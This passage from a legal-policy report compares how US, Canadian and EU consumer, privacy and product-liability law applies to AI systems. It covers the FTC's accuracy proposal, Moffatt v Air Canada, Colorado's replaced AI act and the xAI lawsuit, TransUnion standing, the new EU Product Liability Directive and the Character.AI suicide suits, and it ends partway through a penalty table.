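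Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting interactive software as speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, add that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The lack of a deceived consumer is awkward for the FTC because it had dropped the Rytr case six months earlier on the ground that nobody had shown an injury. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, however, because deception does not require injury.

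The proposal would also weaken the legal advantage a company gains by staying silent about accuracy. If marketing an AI system as helpful implies a promise of accuracy, then marketing a chatbot for health questions might imply that somebody has checked its answers about doses, which would expose Birch to a deception claim too. The FTC has not drawn that conclusion. It took comments on the proposal until July 31, 2026, and even a final policy statement would not bind the courts.

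### What the FTC can make a company pay

A first violation usually results in an order to stop. Until 2021, the FTC often went straight to federal court and obtained refunds for consumers as well. One such case concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans that renewed automatically, at great cost, unless borrowers noticed the fine print and opted out. A court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award because the provision the FTC had used authorises injunctions and does not mention money.

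The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks one of its rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Aster's invented safety tests would probably meet that standard, but Birch's failure to test probably would not, since Birch did not lie to anyone. Birch's silence therefore makes a violation harder to prove and makes refunds unlikely even if the FTC proves one.

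Civil penalties, which go to the government, generally require that the company has violated an earlier order or knowingly broken an FTC rule. The FTC can also seek them from a company that knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else. The maximum set in January 2025 was $53,088 per violation. These limits don't prevent a company from agreeing to pay, as DoNotPay did.

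Drafters can achieve much more with a specific rule than with a general prohibition. Since October 2024, for example, an FTC rule has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones. A shop that used a tool like Rytr to generate reviews from invented customers could face penalties for its first knowing violation.

### Canada's failed AI statute

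Canada also tried to create preventive duties through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the results, publish a plain description of the system and notify a minister if serious harm was likely.

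The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. A chatbot that gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date would have caused no harm under this definition, because a lost vote is neither an injury nor a loss of money or property. The definition limited every duty that depended on harm, so a developer that discovered the fault before an election would not have had to reduce the risk or report it.

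Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) defined biased output separately, based on the grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act. This added a rights element to a law otherwise about injury and loss. AIDA left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, although the government eventually proposed a list that included hiring. Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

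### Misleading claims and Air Canada's chatbot

Canada's Competition Act prohibits representations to the public that are false or misleading in a material respect. A company that makes a claim about its product's performance must also be able to prove that it tested the claim adequately and properly. If Aster sold its chatbot in Canada, it could not meet this requirement because no such tests exist.

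The Canadian penalties can apply to a first breach, unlike most of the FTC's. A company can owe C$10 million or three times what it gained from the deception, whichever is greater. If the gain can't reasonably be calculated, 3 percent of the company's worldwide revenue is used instead of three times the gain. Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to bring misleading-advertising cases before the Competition Tribunal if the tribunal finds that this would be in the public interest, an option the ACLU did not have against Aon.

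Provincial consumer statutes give buyers their own claims, and some of them address omissions more directly. Quebec's statute forbids merchants to leave an important fact out of any representation to a consumer. If Birch advertised its chatbot for health questions without mentioning known errors about doses, a buyer in Quebec could argue that it had omitted an important fact. The statute also protects a less careful person than the FTC's reasonable consumer. In *Richard v Time* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that it protects consumers who are "credulous and inexperienced". The case concerned a mailing that seemed to announce a large cash prize. Under the statute, a court can award punitive damages as well as compensation.

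The most cited Canadian chatbot case did not depend on a consumer statute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

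In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had no reason to expect customers to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

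The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning is still useful against a company whose advertising makes no promises, because a chatbot that answers questions about its owner's products is making representations about them. The reasoning would help less against Birch, whose chatbot gives wrong information about another company's painkillers. A user who overdosed would have to persuade a court that Birch owed a duty of care when giving general health advice.

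### Automated decisions in Quebec

None of these claims helps a rejected job applicant much, because the applicant has bought nothing. Provincial human rights codes bind private employers, but the applicant needs evidence of discrimination. Since January 2026, Ontario has helped a little by requiring employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants.

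Quebec's privacy law goes further. Since September 2023, a business that uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must disclose the information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can have the information corrected, and must get a chance to present their view to an employee who can review the decision.

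Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Quebec's rule may not cover cases where a recruiter nominally makes the decision, but it is broader in that it covers even minor decisions. Employers must also tell applicants that software was involved without waiting to be asked, so applicants don't need to suspect it. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

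### What Canada proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government introduced two bills that would revive parts of the abandoned package. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would be among the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists the proposed duties, which are to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, adopt emergency measures for crises, build in protections for children and publish a digital safety plan. A new commission could audit operators, issue orders and impose penalties. The bill would also prohibit chatbots from posing as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

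These duties would apply whether or not a company makes claims about its chatbot, provided the bill regulates that chatbot. But the bill lists only seven types of harmful content, including material that induces a child to self-harm, incites violence or foments hatred. Wrong advice to an adult about a painkiller is not obviously among them, though it might count as harmful behaviour if the final rules define that broadly. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. One member of Parliament defended the omissions by claiming that settling everything would take a 1,500-page bill.

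The House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on December 5, 2026, and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Companies would then know what the regulator will look for before they write their plans.

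Bill C-36 combines the rights and consumer framings in its wording. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act that expressly recognises privacy as a fundamental right. According to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*, people could ask a company to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision about them, so a request would not necessarily fail because a human was involved, although it can in Quebec. The bill also includes a private right of action and penalties of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue for certain offences. It would probably help people refused a loan more than those refused a job, because the present federal privacy law covers job applicants only in federally regulated industries such as banking.

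Bill C-36 contains no replacement for AIDA (Gowling WLG, *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*). Parliament had still not decided on the bill in mid-September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). In November, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*).

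According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on February 11, 2025, five weeks after AIDA died. It has not ratified the convention. If Parliament passes Bills C-34 and C-36, Canada could cite them in its declaration on private companies as covering chatbots and personal data, but it would still lack a federal law on AI systems in general.

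## AI duties inside a state consumer statute: Colorado

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so American states have written their own. In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions did not discriminate. In May 2026, before that act took effect, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops the heaviest duties. The new act applies from January 1, 2027. It requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision, and gives those people some ways to respond. The legislature put both laws in Part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and made a breach of either one a prohibited trade practice.

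### Two laws under one label

The 2024 act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a home or a loan. It placed a duty of care on deployers and developers (Colorado's word for providers). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that this duty covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The duty did not require equal results for every group. If a company carried out the tasks listed in the act, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

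Colorado's new AI law omits the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, which Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) counts among the most controversial parts of the old law. Companies also no longer have to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
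|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in this act; discrimination law still applies |
| Assess risks in advance | Risk programme and impact assessments by the deployer | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination | None |
| Inform the deployer | Training data, limitations and discrimination risks | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for human review |
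| Notify people before use | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse outcome | The main reasons, and the system's part in them | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correct personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's officials have described the 2024 act as both an anti-discrimination law and a consumer law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) calls it the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act", while the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the 2026 act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), refers to the 2024 act as "consumer protections". Both descriptions are accurate, because the 2024 act took a duty from civil rights law and enforced it through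 a consumer statute. The 2026 act leaves discrimination to the civil rights laws and keeps duties more typical of consumer law, such as notice and correction.

Under the 2024 act, a vendor whose hiring tool marks down people with gaps in their employment history could have been in breach for failing to look for that problem, even if no applicant had complained. The 2026 act instead requires the vendor to tell employers about "known" limitations. A vendor that never tests for bias knows of fewer limitations and has less to disclose, which gives it some reason not to test. The threat of a discrimination suit gives it a reason to test, but only if applicants can find evidence.

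Still, the new law is better for applicants than the list of deletions suggests. It keeps the duties an applicant would notice, and the old impact assessments would have stayed mostly between companies and the attorney general.

### Which decisions count

The 2026 act can cover a tool that only helps a person decide. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the act's definition includes technology that a company uses to "make, guide or assist" a decision. The main limit is that the output must "materially influence" the outcome, which excludes trivial and clerical uses. The act would probably cover an employer whose recruiters read every application but sort them by the software's score, but it would not cover one whose software only checks spelling.

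The attorney general can write rules for the hard cases between these two. Byte Back (2026) describes two alternative tests in the draft rules of August 2026. Under both, certain facts create a presumption that the software materially influenced the decision, which the employer can rebut with evidence of independent human judgment, such as the recruiter's authority to decide differently. The second test would make rebuttal easier, so more of today's hiring software would fall outside the act.

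Colorado's statute largely excludes general-purpose chatbots. The original bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), excluded a chatbot if nobody marketed or configured it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibited using its output for them. Legislators amended the bill during the eleven days it took to pass, so the exact wording in the signed act may differ.

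### One enforcer and a cure period

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act. The Colorado Consumer Protection Act normally also lets injured consumers and local district attorneys sue, but the 2026 act made those provisions inapplicable to the AI duties, as the 2024 act had done for private claims. Applicants are therefore classed as consumers but lack the private right of action that consumers usually have.

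The act helps the attorney general by treating any violation as a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general only has to show a violation, such as a missing notice, and does not have to prove that the company misled anyone, as the FTC would in an ordinary deception case.

Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must notify a company before suing and give it 60 days to correct the violation, if correction is possible. An employer that forgot to send an explanation can still send it, but one that denied someone a human review will find that harder to correct once it has filled the job. The bill as introduced withheld the 60 days from companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

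A cure period makes sense for a new law with unfamiliar paperwork, but it weakens companies' incentive to comply before they receive a first letter. The bill provided a way to assess this effect by requiring the attorney general to report each year, starting in 2028, how many cure periods companies had received and how many they had missed. That requirement is in the same subsection as the cure period, so the reports would also end in 2030.

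### A rejected applicant in Denver

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job at a retail chain in March 2027, and the chain turns her down after a vendor's software gives her a low score. The bill counted job applicants who live in Colorado as consumers, so she does not need to have bought anything to qualify as one.

The chain must have told her that it uses such software, although a clear notice on its careers page would satisfy this duty. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must send her:

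- a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it
- instructions for finding out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights and how to exercise them

The chain may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The bill did not require the chain to say why her score was low, so it required less than EU law does for automated decisions.

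If the software wrongly recorded a two-year employment gap, she can have the record corrected. If the gap is real and an illness caused it, she has no error to correct and cannot demand a different score.

She can also ask for a human review. Under the bill, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. But the chain only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 40,000 people applied for 200 jobs, the chain will probably argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much. The act gives her no way to challenge that argument in court herself.

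If illness caused the gap, her best claim is disability discrimination, which she can pursue herself under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act or federal law. Complying with the AI act would not give the chain a defence. The act may even help her sue the vendor. Under the bill, a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination under state law if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or marketed it. A court would divide fault between the two companies, and the bill voids any contract term that shifts one company's share of the liability to the other.

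Mobley's lawyers had to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers, and it is unclear whether a Colorado applicant could avoid that dispute. A vendor could argue that the act divides fault only when existing discrimination law already makes the vendor liable. The official summary supports this reading, since it describes the provision as allocating fault in cases brought "under existing law". A Colorado court will probably have to decide the question.

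The applicant's main difficulty will be evidence. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, and her lawyers could use these to identify which version of the software scored her. But the records need not show how that version treated disabled applicants as a group. The 2024 act's impact assessments might have contained that information.

### California's rules from the same day

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027. They are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers residents whether or not they have bought anything. A retail chain that hires in both Colorado and California will have to apply two definitions of nearly the same technology.

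California's definition is much narrower, covering software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Zweifel-Keegan. An employer avoids the rules if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. If such a recruiter had seriously considered her score, the Denver applicant would therefore keep her Colorado rights, but California's rules would not cover a Californian applicant in the same position. California also exempts most businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless they handle a great deal of personal data. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofit organisations.

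Where California's rules apply, they give people more. The business must explain beforehand how the software works and what will happen to anyone who opts out. Afterwards, people can ask what output the software produced about them, how it processed their information to produce it, and how the business used that output. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

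An employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal for hiring software if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception gives employers a reason to test for bias, since they may have to prove that they qualify. California's regulations also require privacy risk assessments for significant automated decisions, a preventive duty of the kind that Colorado dropped.

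### Why the first law fell

The 2024 act faced political opposition long before anyone challenged it in court. StateScoop reports that technology companies objected to its expected cost and its effect on innovation. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, also had reservations. Cooper and colleagues quote their warning that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which Polis had set up, drafted a replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*.

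xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. Three days later, with Weiser's agreement, the court suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

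xAI's lawsuit probably hastened the repeal but did not start it, since the working group had finished its draft before xAI sued. The final votes for repeal were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The Justice Department mainly argued that liability for disparate impact compels discrimination, because developers would have to adjust their systems' outputs by race or sex. The argument has some legal support in *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. But Title VII has imposed liability for disparate impact for decades, and the Colorado act required only reasonable care. A vendor could have reduced a disparity by ignoring gaps in every applicant's work history, without treating anyone differently because of race or sex.

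The department also attacked an exemption for AI whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It saw the exemption as permission to discriminate intentionally. That argument seems weaker, since an exemption from the state act would not have excused anyone from Title VII. Colorado never had to answer either argument in a full hearing.

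### The lawsuit and the rules in December 2026

xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act continued after the act was replaced. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement of either the 2024 act or its replacement, and from opening investigations. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to request a preliminary injunction, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the rules were adopted on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to file, and a ruling might take months. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the case was still open and the pause still in place.

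The order covers every violation that occurs before the pause ends, so a company that ignores the act in February 2027 may never face a penalty. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treats it as a general pause. The legislature let only the attorney general enforce the act, so the applicant in Denver would have legal rights in March 2027 that possibly nobody could enforce. The pause would not affect her discrimination claim.

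xAI will have a harder case against the new act. Without a duty to prevent disparate impact, most of the Justice Department's equal protection argument has lost its target. xAI could still argue that compulsory notices and documentation violate free speech, but it would probably first have to show that it sells something the act covers. It has also struggled against another disclosure law. A federal district court refused to block California's requirement that developers disclose information about their training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in April.

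Weiser's office published draft rules in August, revised them on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind future decisions, which is a fair point because Weiser leaves office in January. But the court's pause already gives companies some of the time they want.

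Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups, which also fear conflicts with existing laws. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules. The statute requires final rules by January 1. Davis Polk treats the act as taking effect only once the rules are final, but the official summary gives the January 1 effective date without that condition, so a careful employer would prepare for that date.

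### Federal pre-emption

Under federal pre-emption, federal law overrides state law, but an executive order cannot normally do this by itself. The December 2025 order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. The order claimed that Colorado's first law forced AI models to produce false results. The FTC made a similar complaint in its July 2026 proposal on accuracy. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed the first law. The complaint has little force against the 2026 act, which does not require anyone to change a model's output.

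Only Congress could settle the matter for all states at once. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but in exchange it would regulate more, imposing a federal duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress has not enacted either draft.

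Supporters of federal pre-emption can point out that a retail chain must apply different definitions in Denver and Los Angeles starting on the same day. That burden is real and will grow as more states legislate. The best reply is that federal law has no general equivalent of the Colorado notice. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, many rejected applicants would again have no way of learning that software had scored them.

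The effect of any federal law would depend heavily on its wording. A law that overrode only state rules on AI development might remove the vendor's duty to document its product but still require employers to give applicants notices explaining the software's role. Employers would then have to get the necessary information from vendors by contract.

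## Bringing a claim: standing, proof and penalties

A notice like Colorado's tells a rejected applicant that software influenced the decision. To get a remedy, she still has to persuade a court to hear her case and then prove what the software did. Even if a claimant wins, the company may have no money left. Anyone still suing the chatbot company Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, faces this risk.

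### Standing in the United States

US federal courts hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. The most important ruling on standing for AI claims is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). It concerned the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute that Kistler and Bhaumik are suing Eightfold under.

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold an alert that checked only people's first and last names against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, so it flagged innocent people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez found this out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them $60 million, later cut to $40 million, according to JD Supra. But TransUnion had given third parties misleading reports on only 1,853 of them, according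 to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*.

By five votes to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false alerts, because their injury resembled defamation, which courts have long recognised. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the majority compared them to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might later send them out could support an injunction if it was serious enough, but not damages. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the dissenters that Congress had given each person a right to careful handling of their file, and that violating this right was a sufficient injury. The dissenters thus treated a breach of a consumer statute much like a rights violation.

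The Eightfold theory rests on a missing disclosure or copy, and the ruling makes it harder to use than it first appears. Eightfold's scores reached employers, which helps the applicants. But TransUnion's reports resembled defamation because they were misleading, and an undisclosed score may be accurate. The Court also rejected claims from people who had received information from TransUnion in the wrong format, because they had not shown that the format made any difference to them. In federal court, Eightfold's applicants would have a safer claim if they could show what they would have done with a copy, such as correcting an error before the employer decided.

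State courts can also hear claims under the Act, and the federal Constitution's standing rule does not bind them. Thomas predicted that companies might therefore regret their victory. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business lobby group, welcomes *TransUnion* for making class actions harder to certify, but also devotes a chapter to defending against such lawsuits in state courts.

Many consumers can't sue in either court system because they have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such terms against customers who objected to paying about $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. Hardly anyone will arbitrate alone over $30, so most such claims are never brought. Calling the harm a rights violation doesn't help much, since the Court has also enforced arbitration of age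 discrimination claims.

Whether the claimant has a contract matters more. A chatbot subscriber almost always has one, but a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot does not. In September 2025, a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms when he was fifteen. Arbitration clauses do not bind an attorney general or a federal agency, which is a strong argument for public enforcement of consumer duties.

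### Collective actions in the European Union

The AI Act gives consumer organisations a clear way to sue, but not individuals. *Article 110*, on the European Commission's website, adds the Act to the annex of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive. Organisations approved by a member state can sue a trader whose breach of any law in that annex harms, or may harm, consumers as a group.

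The organisation can get an order stopping the breach without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. An Austrian consumer group could thus sue a company for hiding that its new chatbot is a machine, without finding any user who was deceived. A private group bringing the same case in a US federal court would probably lack standing. Compensation is harder to obtain because the directive provides a procedure for claiming it but no new right to it, so consumers must already have that right under EU or national law. Each member state also decides whether its residents have to opt in to a compensation claim.

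The drawback is that "consumer" covers only people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A company could argue that the rejected applicant in Vienna was pursuing her profession when she applied. If a court agreed, workers could not use the collective procedure of a law written partly to protect their fundamental rights. The GDPR partly fills this gap by letting nonprofit groups represent anyone whose data a company has misused, normally at that person's request. Brazil's public civil actions are not limited to consumers.

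The procedure will also be of limited use until December 2027. For now, consumer groups can enforce the Act's bans and chatbot rules, but not the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed.

### Proof under the new EU product rules

The EU's 1985 law on defective products didn't make clear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Chatbots already on sale by then stay under the old law, and courts will probably have to decide when an update turns an old chatbot into a new product.

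The manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought the product, and contract terms cannot remove that right. The directive covers free software that a company supplies commercially, but exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Birch, the imaginary company whose health chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of painkiller, shows how the directive makes this easier. If Birch launches the chatbot in Austria in 2027 and a user's liver fails after she follows its advice, her case could go as follows:

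1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and her hospital records. The court can then order Birch to disclose relevant evidence, including its tests for dosing errors. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. If Birch fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
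3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Liver failure is a typical result of an overdose of some painkillers.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

Birch can rebut each presumption. In most member states it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It cannot escape liability by arguing that the chatbot was safe at launch if Birch's later update, or the lack of one, made it unsafe. Birch's silence about safety, which helps it in an American deception case, hardly matters under the directive.

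Birch's best defence would be that bad advice is not a defective product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The CJEU held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 directive. The recitals of the new directive still exclude information as such. But the newspaper printed exactly what its columnist had written, whereas Birch's software composed the answer itself, and Birch could have tested the software or blocked questions about doses. The user seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

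The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Discrimination and privacy breaches do not count by themselves. A company's breach of the AI Act's safety requirements can therefore help a person with liver failure prove a defect, but it can't help a rejected job applicant under this directive, even though the Act lists hiring as high-risk.

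In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law that would have helped her, the AI Liability Directive. It covered claims based on a company's fault, including discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

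The applicant therefore has to rely on EU equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, but those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that an engineer of Russian origin, rejected twice for the same job, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. However, a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer. An explanation under the GDPR may now give applicants more information.

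Incident reports might eventually help too. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the draft treats the discriminatory selection of job applicants by AI as an example of a serious incident. But the reports go to authorities, so an applicant would need an equality body or a court to get one.

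### The chatbot death suits

American courts faced a similar question after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her suit and related ones included claims of negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

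The First Amendment makes it hard to sue over words alone, so Garcia's lawyers challenged the app's design, including the way it presented characters as real people. The company replied that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside product liability, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. A judge has to assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the design had caused Sewell's death.

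Her distinction has a precedent in a 1991 case about a mushroom guide. Two readers relied on the guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, but suggested that software might be one if it failed to do what its designers intended. A user harmed by Birch's chatbot in the United States would therefore be wise to base a claim more on the missing tests and filters than on the sentence that recommended the dose.

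No jury heard Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. Other courts may follow Judge Conway's reasoning but do not have to. Goldman, a law professor, had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope".

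In March 2026, however, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for social media designs that had harmed a woman who used the platforms as a child. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that her lawyers challenged features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. The companies reportedly plan to appeal. The verdict concerned social media rather than chatbots, but it shows that a jury will accept an argument based on design.

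The suits probably also changed Character.AI's behaviour. In October 2025, facing more lawsuits and an FTC inquiry, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. The change may have protected other children, but it came more than a year and a half after Sewell's death.

### How to compare the maximum penalties

A company deciding whether to comply also has to consider the penalties a public authority could impose. European laws mostly cap them at a share of turnover, and American laws at an amount per violation.

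| Law | Maximum penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | The higher figure, or the lower one for small companies |
| AI Act, most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same |
| GDPR, main principles and individual rights | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | The higher figure |
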